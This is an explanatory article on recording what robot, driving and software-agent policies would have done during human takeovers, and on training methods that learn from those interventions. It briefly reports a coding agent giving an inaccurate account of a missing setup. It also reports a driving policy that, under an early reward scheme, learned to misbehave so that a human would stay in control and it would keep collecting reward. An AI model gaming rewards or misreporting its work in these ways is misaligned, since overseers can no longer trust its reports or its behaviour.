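# Logging What an AI Would Have Done During Human Takeovers

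## What a takeover record contains

Self-driving cars, robots and software agents often work under the supervision of a person who can take control. After a takeover, the system can keep computing the action it would have taken, and engineers can store that action next to what the person did. Developers train later versions of the system on these records. Companies and researchers also use them to estimate what would have happened without the person. Some of the interest in the records comes from the harder question of whether they show what goal the system was pursuing.

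*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot systems, gives the example of a robot arm that reaches for a mug and misses. An operator takes control and corrects the motion, then the robot resumes and finishes the task by itself. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) taught a real arm to hang mugs on a rack, and their design shows what happens at each stage of such an episode.

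At first the policy is in control. A policy is the function, usually a trained neural network, that turns a system's observations into an action or a planned path. The mug-hanging policy observes two camera images, seven joint angles and the last gripper command. These observations only partly reveal the state, which is the actual situation of the arm, mug and rack. For example, an image can show the mug's shape without showing whether the gripper is touching it. Each action is a list of eight numbers: a target angle for each of the seven joints and a gripper command. The arm carries out eight actions in about a quarter of a second, and then the policy plans again.

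The takeover begins when the operator touches a small motorised replica of the robot arm. The replica has been following the policy's commands, so its pose already matches the arm's. Copper tape on the grip detects the operator's hand, and the operator's movements then drive the robot. "Takeover" means both this moment and the period of human control that follows. In the driving industry, "disengagement" means that the driver or the system switches off automated mode, though legal definitions are narrower and have changed over the years.

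While the operator steers, the policy keeps predicting actions. These are called would-have actions because they have no effect on the robot. The executed action is the command that reached the motors. Ai and colleagues store both at every time step, with the observation and a label for who is in control. The executed action can be a mixture of the policy's and the operator's commands. On a larger two-armed robot in the same project, control shifts gradually from the policy's commands to the operator's over the first two seconds of a takeover.

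After the operator lets go of the mug-hanging arm, the system waits half a second in case the hand only slipped, then discards any old plan and requests a new one. The arm holds still until the new plan arrives. Ai and colleagues warn that these temporary hold commands are not valid counterfactual predictions, so anyone using a log to find what the AI would have done has to filter them out.

### Three ways to obtain a would-have action

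The most direct way to record what an AI would have done during a takeover is to keep its policy running on live inputs and save the outputs without carrying them out, which engineers call shadow mode. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, did this with a robot arm whose policy predicts 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of motion. The system requests a new prediction every 10 actions, whether the policy or the operator is in control. If the operator takes over at step *r* and steers for *M* steps, the record of what the policy would have done contains the predictions from every scheduled time *t* with *r* ≤ *t* < *r* + *M*. A four-second takeover yields eight predictions. The operator sees each one through a headset as a coloured trail in the workspace, and hands back control once the trail looks acceptable.

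Live recording needs a policy that still receives sensor data during the takeover and a logger that stores the policy's output separately from the command sent to the motors. It captures what the deployed software produced at the time. However, many robot policies generate their predictions from random noise, so the log holds only one sample, and another might have differed. The larger limit is that the operator has been moving the arm. Two seconds into the takeover, the policy is responding to a scene that the operator created, so its prediction doesn't show where the arm would be by then if nobody had stepped in.

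A developer can also reconstruct the action afterwards by feeding the recorded observations back into the policy. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) does this with logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. At each takeover, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including sensor data, the model's outputs and the driver's corrections. After filtering, the researchers had 11,162 segments, and they ran a frozen copy of the deployed model on them to generate new plans. Each plan is a six-second path chosen from 32 candidates. The model replans ten times a second, so even in ordinary automated driving the car follows only the first part of any plan.

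A developer can rerun the policy with software versions that did not exist on the day of the takeover. But to find out what that car would have done, the developer needs the version it was running and every input in the form the policy received it, including any memory. For example, the mug-hanging policy reads two consecutive observations, and the system clears this history at each takeover, so a replay that kept the history would give the network inputs it never received.

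Rerunning the policy on recorded images cannot show the consequences of its actions, because the images stay the same whatever the policy outputs. Comparing the policy's output with the human's action at recorded states is an open-loop comparison. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. The two methods can give very different results. Gao and colleagues cite an evaluation of six versions of a robot policy in which the match with recorded actions correlated only weakly with success on the real robot (r = 0.31), while success in a visually matched simulator correlated strongly (r = 0.92).

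To find the consequences of what the policy would have done, a developer has to simulate a continuation. The simulation starts with the world as it was at the takeover, and the policy carries on without the human. Waymo has replayed takeovers of its cars in this way. A collision or touch that occurs only in such a simulation is a simulated contact.

This approach needs far more than the other two because it requires a model of the vehicle, the sensors and everyone else on the road. Ren and colleagues rebuilt 596 driving scenes from takeover logs they had kept out of training. Their platform moves the simulated car according to the policy's plan and renders what its cameras and laser scanner would pick up from the new position. The surrounding traffic still follows its logged path, so this kind of simulation cannot show how other people would have reacted. A driver who braked for the real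 car brakes at the same moment in the simulation, wherever the simulated car is.

For robots, the weak point is more often physical contact. Gao and colleagues report a cabinet-handling experiment in which an exact digital copy of the scene gave 100% success in simulation but 25% in reality. Takeovers inside a simulator need no reconstruction, because the program already holds the exact state, but they are still subject to the simulator's errors in friction and contact. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark of this type, one person used a 3D mouse to make all 2,823 attempts on a simulated arm.

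### Takeover, shadow driving and approval

How much a would-have action can show also depends on who was in control beforehand. In the mug episode, the policy was in control until the takeover, so it had partly caused the state at that point, including the bad grasp.

The person may take over unasked, as that operator did, or at the system's request. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) covers cars at Level 3 of the industry's automation scale, which drive themselves under defined conditions but need a driver ready to take over when asked. Software agents raise the same issue. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although the source code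 showed it. After the first error, a supervisor could have taken control, checked the agent's later claims more carefully, or let it continue.

A policy can also run in shadow mode from start to finish and never have control. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes a research van at the Technical University of Munich with separate modes for shadow running and autonomous driving. In "measurement driving", the van's electronics disconnect the software from the steering, throttle and brakes, but the software can still run in what the researchers call ghost mode. In autonomous mode, the software drives and a safety driver can override it. Ghost-mode logs, like the shadow-mode data Tesla has gathered from customers' cars, contain no takeovers or handbacks. A human's driving produced every situation in them, so the policy's small errors could not compound, and an event like the mug-hanging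 arm's failed grasp could not appear.

In the remaining setting, the agent proposes an action and a person decides whether to accept it. *Spatial Action Review* (2026) describes a dashboard for electron microscopy on which an AI model proposes a point in an image. A supervisor accepts the point, escalates the region to an expert, holds it for a stricter check, or flags the case so that developers can revise the model or its prompt. The log records each decision and the threshold in force at the time. Approval queues for software agents follow the same pattern. A refused proposal is already a record of what the agent would have done, so nobody has to reconstruct it. However, a proposal can go out of date while it waits for a decision. *RoboDoctor* (2026), a robot system that separates proposing a motion from executing it, discards the old proposal as soon as a new observation arrives.

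### The fields of a useful record

Gao and colleagues say intervention records should separate the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed segments, and should store what triggered the takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. Elsewhere in the survey, they add timestamps, the reason an episode ended, and the policy's version if it is still learning.

The field recording who held control matters most when the episode ends well. By the survey's rule, the mug episode is an assisted success even though the robot completed the last part alone. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also calls for recording which later outcomes may count for or against an earlier decision. It cites TORL-VLA, a robot-learning system whose training method gives the policy no credit for any success that came after a human intervened. The paper warns that without such records,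 one intervention can count as safety, training data and evidence of autonomy all at once.

The trigger matters because people take over for different reasons. Gao and colleagues distinguish a protective withdrawal from a demonstration of how to recover the task. An operator who pulls the robot arm away from a bystander has not shown how to grasp a mug, and a training program that does not distinguish the two will learn the withdrawal as a grasping technique.

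Proposed and executed actions need separate fields. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), adds the motion that sensors measured, since a command records only what the system intended. *RoboDoctor* likewise treats a policy's proposal as evidence of the intended joint positions, not of whether the object moved or the task succeeded. A would-have action is never executed, so sensors cannot measure the motion it would have produced.

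With precise times, a reader can distinguish a bad plan from a late one. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists all seven takeovers in a field test of a slow-moving vehicle. In one entry, the driver used brake and steering after 39 seconds of automated driving, at 1.45 metres per second, when the image behind the current plan was 1.63 seconds old. A rater who did not know which controller was running attributed this takeover and three others to plan errors, one to a stale command and two to external causes.

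Many logs don't record what the policy would have done during a takeover. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers training across 96 robots, describes storing each successful trajectory with a flag on each frame for whether the policy or a human acted. Those fields are enough for training on the human's actions, but getting the policy's would-have actions from them would require rerunning the policy.

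The following log is invented. It shows how the mug episode might look with the fields filled in.

| Time (s) | In control | Trigger | Policy's proposed action | Executed action | Policy version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Policy | None | Close gripper | Close gripper | 3.1 | Gripper misses the mug |
| 1.5 | Human | Operator touches grip | Lift and move to rack | Open gripper | 3.1 | Gripper open beside the mug |
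| 3.0 | Human | None | Close gripper | Move 3 cm left | 3.1 | Handle between the fingers |
| 4.5 | Human | None | Close gripper | Close gripper | 3.1 | Mug held |
| 6.0 | Policy | Operator releases grip | Lift and move to rack | Lift and move to rack | 3.1 | Mug on rack, assisted success |

At 1.5 seconds the policy proposes to carry away a mug it isn't holding, which is a clear error. At 4.5 seconds the proposal matches the operator's action, although the operator is still in control, so a rule that marked every proposal during a takeover as wrong would mislabel this one. The entry at 3.0 seconds is harder to judge. Closing the gripper there would have missed the mug again, but the gripper was open beside the mug only because the operator had just opened it. Without the takeover, the policy would have been moving toward the rack with an empty gripper.

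People who work with takeover records disagree about which parts are worth using. Some train only on the human's correction. Others also use the overridden action, typically as the worse option in a preference pair, which is two actions for the same situation with one labelled better. Some treat would-have actions, rerun or simulated, as evidence about safety, and others think outsiders can learn little from takeover data. They disagree on three questions. The first is whether a takeover shows that the machine was wrong, since *InterScenes* (2026) reports that some drivers act before any measured risk becomes critical. The second is how long a would-have action stays valid after a human has changed the scene. The third is whether such actions reveal latent intent, a goal or plan that would guide an agent across many situations, including ones where someone stopped it.

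## Learning from the correction and the moment of takeover

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to use the human's actions, or just the fact that the human took over and when, and ignore what the machine would have done. This approach grew out of imitation learning, in which a developer records an expert doing a task and trains a policy to output the expert's action in each recorded situation.

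### Why copying demonstrations fails

A policy trained on demonstrations has data only on the states the expert visited. When the policy is in control, a small error takes it off the expert's path, where it has less data and is more likely to make another error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a clear case in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because no demonstration showed what to do from there. More demonstrations didn't help, since the expert never got stuck.

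The size of the problem depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. At each step there is a chance of about ε that the policy makes its first mistake. In the worst case it then pays the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. Adding this up over *T* steps gives the bound for plain imitation:

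cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²ε

Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the extra loss. The loss does grow this fast on some problems, so a better proof could not remove the square from the bound.

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's answers in the states the learner reaches by itself.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
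2. That policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the system records every state it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the action it would take in each of those states.
4. The developer adds the new pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for *N* rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

A more general version tosses a weighted coin at every step to decide whether the expert's action or the learner's reaches the controls, and reduces the expert's share from round to round. The bound for DAgger, after enough rounds, is:

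cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + *uT*ε<sub>*N*</sub> + a constant

Here ε<sub>*N*</sub> is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected over all *N* rounds, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Take a 30-second task with 20 actions a second, or 600 steps, and an error rate of 0.1% for both bounds. The first bound allows an extra cost of 360. If the expert can always recover from a mistake in five steps, so that *u* is 5, the second allows 3 plus the constant. But if a single error can ruin the rest of the task, *u* grows with *T* and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

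Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track with no barriers. A policy trained by plain imitation kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps the human demonstrated. The DAgger policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

### Letting the human choose when to take control

DAgger's third step is hard for people. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that someone would have to label 600 states for every attempt at a 30-second robot task. That person would also have to guess the right motion for each state without feeling the arm respond.

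A driver who labels live gets no feedback if their steering has no effect on the car. If their steering takes effect only at random times, they feel something like a delay in the controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that both conditions make people steer differently from how they normally would, which makes the labels worse. DAgger also puts a half-trained policy in control of a real vehicle.

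In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the policy drives until the human supervisor judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The supervisor then takes exclusive control, brings the car back to a safe state and returns control with a button. Only the steps under human control go into the training set. Every label is therefore an action the human took while the car responded, whereas in DAgger the human's chosen action might never reach the controls.

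Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 steps of demonstration and added up to 2,000 expert labels in each of five rounds. In the test drives, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and plain imitation had one collision and six departures. The tests used only five obstacle layouts, so the result is a reason to test further, as Kelly and colleagues presented it.

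Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of takeovers by itself. Their policy was an ensemble of networks trained for the same job, and they logged how much the networks' outputs varied each time the human stepped in. They set a threshold at the average over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it. The supervisor's timing had therefore helped identify where the policy was unreliable. The method needs a person who notices danger fast enough to act, and they ruled it out for tasks where nobody can.

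### Giving corrections more weight

HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did on its own. Mandlekar and colleagues, working with robot arms, noted that a policy retrained on the corrections alone may behave quite differently from the one the human was correcting, and make new mistakes where no correction exists. Keeping the policy's own executed actions in the training set keeps the new policy close to the old one. However, those actions usually far outnumber the human's, so the corrections can have too little influence on training.

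Their solution, intervention-weighted regression, stores policy steps and human steps separately and draws equal numbers of each for every training batch. If a log holds 9,000 policy steps and 1,000 human steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a policy step. They reason that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, such as lining up a coffee pod with its slot, where only a precise sequence of actions works.

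On a simulated task of threading a rod through a ring, the method succeeded 87.3% of the time, against 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 74.7% for mixing the same kinds of data without balancing. On a simulated coffee machine task with three operators, it succeeded 87.5% of the time, against 69.6%. The weighting itself is the likely cause, because success was again 87.3% when Mandlekar and colleagues applied their method to the threading data that HG-DAgger had collected.

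Balancing still has a flaw. It trains the policy to copy the steps just before each takeover, which are often the mistakes that made the human step in. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, removed these steps in a system called Sirius, which sorts its data into four classes:

- Full human demonstrations keep their natural share of the training data.
- Human corrections rise to 50% of the training data.
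- The 15 robot actions before each takeover get a weight of zero.
- All other robot actions fill the remaining share.

The weight of a step is its class's target share divided by its actual share. For example, suppose a log contains 10% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% pre-takeover steps and 75% other robot steps. A correction has a weight of 5, a demonstration 1, a pre-takeover step 0 and an ordinary robot step about 0.53. The window of 15 actions lasts roughly two seconds, the operator's average reaction time in the experiments.

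Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of deployment and retraining on two tasks in simulation and two on a real robot, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They reported success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than the best earlier methods, including intervention-weighted regression. Performance peaked when corrections made up half the training data. Treating pre-takeover steps like any other robot steps made the policy worse, which supports the idea that the timing of a takeover carries information that the correction alone does not.

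With memory capped at 500 attempts, Sirius did at least as well as with all of its data, provided it deleted the attempts with the fewest takeovers first. For one task, 500 attempts were about 15% of the full log. But a single operator supervised each experiment, so the two-second window and perhaps some of the gains reflect one person's reactions and tolerance for risk.

### Turning the takeover into a penalty

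Each of these methods trains the policy to copy the human, so a clumsy operator produces a clumsy policy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. When a human takes over at step *t*, the action executed at step *t* − 1 gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, so the policy learns to act in ways that don't lead to takeovers.

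In this invented example, a car approaches a parked van and the driver takes over at step 4. The table shows how each method would use the five steps.

| Step | In control | Executed action | HG-DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression | Sirius | RLIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy | Hold speed | Discard | Copy | Ignore | 0 |
| 2 | Policy | Drift towards the van | Discard | Copy | Ignore | 0 |
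| 3 | Policy | Speed up | Discard | Copy | Ignore | −1 |
| 4 | Human | Brake hard | Copy | Copy with extra weight | Copy with extra weight | 0 |
| 5 | Human | Steer around the van | Copy | Copy with extra weight | Copy with extra weight | 0 |

RLIF penalises step 3, the last action the policy executed. The penalty also affects earlier steps, because reinforcement learning scores an action by the rewards that follow it. If each step of delay reduces the penalty by 10% and no other takeover follows, step 3 has a total of −1, step 2 has −0.9 and step 1 has −0.81. Drifting towards the van is therefore penalised too, even though the driver had not yet reacted. The table doesn't show what the policy would have done at step 4. All four methods would treat the episode the same way whether the policy would have kept accelerating or braked.

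RLIF never trains the policy to imitate the braking, so the driver doesn't need to be near-optimal. In a similar example from Luo and colleagues, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has shown a poor way to drive but has correctly identified a situation to avoid. People often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well.

RLIF does need the takeovers to be well timed. In the simulated tests, a program played the human. It acted with one policy, which could be very poor, and used a separate, often better method to judge whether the learner's action was worse than its own. On a two-legged walking task, the acting policy scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference controller. RLIF scored 103 after learning from the program's takeovers, and HG-DAgger scored 12. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF scored only 19.

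The theory leads to the same conclusion. Apart from a shared error term, the bound on how far DAgger falls short of the best possible policy depends on how well the human acts, while the bound for RLIF depends on the better of the human's actions and the standard by which the human judges. Late or needless takeovers weaken that standard. RLIF also gives no penalty for a fault that the supervisor cannot see.

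With a human supervising a physical robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. It succeeded in every test after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also unfolded a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

A method for self-driving cars in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to using the machine's overridden action. It penalised takeovers and also trained the policy to copy the human. It replayed a correction more often when its value estimate for the human's action was well above its estimate for the action the current policy would choose in the same state. But this comparison used the policy's choice during training, not the action the car was about to take when the human took over, and it affected only how often a correction was replayed.

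### Corrections in current robot training

HG-DAgger is still a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares against it and the newer HIL-SERL on five real robot tasks. Recent methods mostly combine corrections with a reward for finishing the task, so the policy can learn from its own successes and improve on its teacher.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, which starts training with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when needed, and a trained classifier gives a reward only if the task succeeds. Each training batch draws half its steps from the demonstrations and half from the robot's practice. The learning algorithm can use actions from any source, so it evaluates a correction by its results instead of simply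 copying it.

The tasks included assembling a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The robot reached near-perfect success on most of them after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Its success rate was on average 101% higher than with imitation learning, and it worked 1.8 times as fast. Both methods used the same amount of human data, so most of the gain must have come from how HIL-SERL learned from practice.

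The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar mixture to a much larger model. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The robot attempts a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and experts may take over to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action counts as better than expected if it improves on that prediction. The vision-language-action model then trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input marking which actions were better. Developers can set this input to request better actions when the robot is working.

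On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Those gains come from autonomous practice and corrections together, so they don't isolate the effect of the corrections. Still, they show that a large commercial model can improve from deployment without any record of what it would have done while a human was in control.

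The remaining drawback is that takeovers use up the operator's time. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) hands most of them to software. A scheduling network chooses between the learning policy and two automated helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other builds a plan from basic motions and the estimated positions of objects. A human can still override everything for safety. The robot learns from the helpers' executed actions as HIL-SERL learns from a person's, and the scheduler regularly lets the policy work unassisted to test how good it has become.

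Lin and colleagues compared the system with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, including USB insertion and towel folding, with 60 test attempts per task.

| | UniIntervene++ | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Average success after training | 89.67% | 83.67% |
| Training steps under human control | 0.77% | 54.03% |

Although human control dropped, helpers or humans still controlled 56.04% of the training steps, so the policy received about as much assistance as it did under HIL-SERL. Lin and colleagues tested removing the planning helper in two tasks, and success fell to zero in both. The method therefore suits tasks for which engineers can already build a fairly good controller. Assistance declined as the policy improved. On a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

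### Why these methods leave out the overridden action

The best argument for this approach is that only the human's action was executed, so the log has a result only for that action. When an operator moves the gripper three centimetres to the left, the log shows where the gripper ended up and whether the next grasp worked, but not what would have happened if the machine's proposal had been executed instead.

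This matters most for reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL improves its estimate of an action's value by comparing it with the reward that followed and the estimated value of the next state. An action the AI would have taken, but didn't, has neither a reward nor a next state. To mark it as bad, a developer has to assume it was bad because the operator took over, or trust a simulator to fill in the result. The operator's action doesn't require this because its results were recorded, and those results can show that a correction was poor.

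The argument is weaker for methods that only copy the human's actions. HG-DAgger trains on those actions whether or not they worked, so it benefits from their consequences only indirectly, because the operator could see the car or arm respond and adjust. Sirius has a little more protection, because the operator stayed involved until every task had succeeded.

Copying the human's correction can also make some overridden actions less likely. When a policy that assigns probabilities to actions raises the probability of the human's choice, it has to lower others. If it already gave that choice a high probability, the correction changes very little, so a needless takeover does less harm here than under RLIF, where it still carries the full −1 penalty. But copying doesn't specifically target the action the machine was about to take. If the right grasp and the wrong one are only a few millimetres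 apart, training on the right one can make both more likely. Developers who want the policy to distinguish the two grasps have a reason to train against the overridden action as well.

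## Using the overridden action as a negative label

If a log stores the action the policy would have taken next to the operator's executed action, each time step of a takeover can supply two training labels. The policy can learn to imitate the operator's action in that state and avoid its own. Developers who use both labels argue that imitation alone does too little to suppress the mistake, so the policy repeats it and the operator has to keep stepping in.

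The log has no result for the action the AI would have taken, so these developers set that action's value or probability directly, assuming the person was right to overrule it. For example, a car's policy might output a steering angle of 5° right, towards a parked van, and the driver takes over and steers 10° left. Training then treats 10° left as better than 5° right in that situation.

### HACO and the gap between two values

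In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) used a method called HACO to train a policy to drive a simulated car. A person watches the car drive and presses a paddle beside the steering wheel to take over. At each step of a takeover, the system stores the state *s*, the policy's action *a*<sub>n</sub> and the human's action *a*<sub>h</sub>.

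The car gets no reward for reaching its destination. Instead, a network learns a proxy value *Q*(*s*, *a*), which represents how much the human would approve of action *a* in state *s*. During takeovers, training minimises this gap:

*Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>n</sub>) − *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>h</sub>)

The gap shrinks when the value of the human's action rises or the value of the machine's action falls. At every step, with or without a takeover, a second part of the training moves the value of the executed action towards the discounted value of the action the policy would take next. An action therefore gains value if it leads to a state where the policy has good options. The policy learns to choose actions with high values and gets a bonus for varying its actions.

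HACO also charges a cost for causing a takeover. Without it, the trained agents drove off the road and completed no test routes. Each action consists of two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The cost depends on the angle between the machine's arrow and the human's:

*C* = 1 − (*a*<sub>n</sub> · *a*<sub>h</sub>) / (‖*a*<sub>n</sub>‖ ‖*a*<sub>h</sub>‖)

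The penalty is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. HACO applies it only at the first step of a takeover. A separate network predicts the total future penalty for each action, and the policy learns to keep that total low. The policy can therefore also become less likely to take actions that lead up to a takeover.

Li and colleagues based the cost on the angle between the human's action and the policy's because people react late. By the time the driver takes over, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost would penalise the correction. When they tried a fixed cost of 1, the trained car never left its starting point. But the angle ignores the size of an action. If the policy brakes gently and the human brakes hard, both with the wheel straight, the cost is 0, even though weak braking may be why the human took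 over.

The main experiment used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates new road layouts, with 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. HACO trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and a human was in control for about 8,300 of those steps. After training, the car reached its destination in 83% of test drives. Intervention-weighted regression, which copies the human's corrections with extra weight, reached 64% after 50,000 steps, and HG-DAgger reached 4%. The best conventional reinforcement learning method reached 82%, but it took a million steps and had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

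In CARLA, a more detailed simulator, HACO needed 8,000 steps to match the 35% success rate of a reinforcement learning method trained for 500,000. These results support learning from takeovers, but they don't show how much the negative label contributed. Li and colleagues tested HACO without the takeover cost, but not with the human's label alone.

### Fixed values for both actions

HACO's gap has no natural stopping point, because training can always reduce it further by making one value higher and the other lower. Proxy value propagation (PVP), which dates from 2023, gives both values a target. As Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, the human's action should have a value of +1 and the overridden action a value of −1. The loss at each takeover step is:

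(*Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>h</sub>) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>n</sub>) + 1)²

Multiplying out the squares gives twice HACO's gap, plus the squares of both values and a constant. The squared values stop the gap from growing without limit.

In the parked-van example, suppose the network starts with a value of 0.5 for the machine's 5° right and 0.1 for the human's 10° left, so the policy prefers to steer towards the van. The PVP loss is (0.1 − 1)² + (0.5 + 1)² = 3.06. One update moves each value against the slope of the loss, multiplied by a learning rate, here 0.1:

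- The slope for the human's action is 2 × (0.1 − 1) = −1.8, so its value rises by 0.18.
- The slope for the machine's action is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3, so its value falls by 0.3.

With HACO's gap, the slopes are always −1 and +1, so each value moves by 0.1.

| | Human: 10° left | Machine: 5° right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After one PVP update | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| After one HACO update | 0.20 | 0.40 |

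After one PVP update, the human's steering angle has the higher value. PVP's steps get smaller as the values approach +1 and −1, while HACO's stay the same size. The example treats the two values as separate numbers and leaves out the other training terms. In the real system, the learning rate is 0.0001 and a neural network stores the values, so each update is much smaller and changes the values of similar angles too.

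PVP then spreads these values to steps where nobody took over. For each executed action, it minimises:

(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′))²

Here *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is 0.99. If the best action in the next state has a value of 1, the action that led there moves towards 0.99. An action ten steps earlier moves towards about 0.90. The formula passes back only the best next value, so the −1 stays at the state where the human overruled the machine. In RLIF, the takeover penalty also counts against earlier steps. PVP's driving version uses the value of the policy's own choice instead of the true maximum, so a low value can still spread to earlier steps while the policy prefers the overridden action.

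A reward-based update can't use the overridden action, because that action has no recorded next state. A simpler scheme of rewarding the human's action with +1 and the machine's with −1 would therefore be left with only the +1. When Peng and colleagues tried this in early tests, the policy learned to misbehave so that the human would stay in control and it would keep receiving the reward.

In the MetaDrive tests, people used a keyboard to supervise each method. The CARLA tests used a steering wheel.

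| | MetaDrive: human steps | MetaDrive: success | CARLA: human steps | CARLA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 85.7% | 6,600 | 73% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 35,800 | 46.5% | 5,700 | 60% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% | 6,800 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 13.9% | 4,800 | 40% |

PVP also learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in 16 minutes, with a human in control for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. Peng and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint and ran most of the human-supervised comparisons only once, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

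The most surprising result in the table is HACO's 13.9% success rate in MetaDrive, far below its original 83%. With a gamepad, it fell to zero. Peng and colleagues explain that people using a gamepad tend to push the stick to its limits, and that HACO's unbounded values reinforce these extremes. In CARLA, replacing PVP's fixed values with a HACO-style gap cut success from 73% to 27%, which supports that explanation. But HACO reached only 35.5% in MetaDrive even with a steering wheel, the device used in the original experiment. The two papers share three authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause. Results from a single supervisor or a single run may be hard to repeat.

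Removing the value spreading cut PVP's success rate in MetaDrive from 85.7% to 22%. There was no test without the −1 label, so PVP's advantage over intervention-weighted regression could come from that label, from the spreading, or from both.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps HACO's value gap and takeover cost and adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. The system simulates how the drivers behind would respond to the car's action and estimates the change in their average speed. In MetaDrive, HAIM-DRL succeeded in 85% of test drives, against 83% for HACO, a difference within the variation between runs. The disturbance rate fell from 0.038 to 0.0023. Both methods use the overridden action in the same way, so comparing them doesn't show how much the negative label helps.

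### Training on real robots

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applied PVP to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. Its version, PVP4Real, keeps the +1 and −1 labels but also trains the policy to copy the human's actions directly. The +1 label and the copying both train the policy to choose the human's action, while the −1 label trains it to avoid its own overridden one.

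The robots chose a new speed and turning rate five times a second. In one task, the wheeled robot had to travel down a corridor using only colour and depth images. In the other, both robots had to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. Each policy trained from scratch for about 2,000 steps, or seven minutes of supervision. With hardware and computing delays, training took up to 15 minutes.

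Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real with plain imitation from a similar amount of human demonstration, with 20 trials for each test. These are some of the results:

| Test | PVP4Real | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: move straight | 100% | 25% |
| Corridor: avoid fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Corridor: avoid a moving person | 90% | 45% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 100% | 60% |
| Wheeled robot: follow a person who stops suddenly | 85% | 45% |
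| Four-legged robot: follow a person who turns sharply | 100% | 0% |

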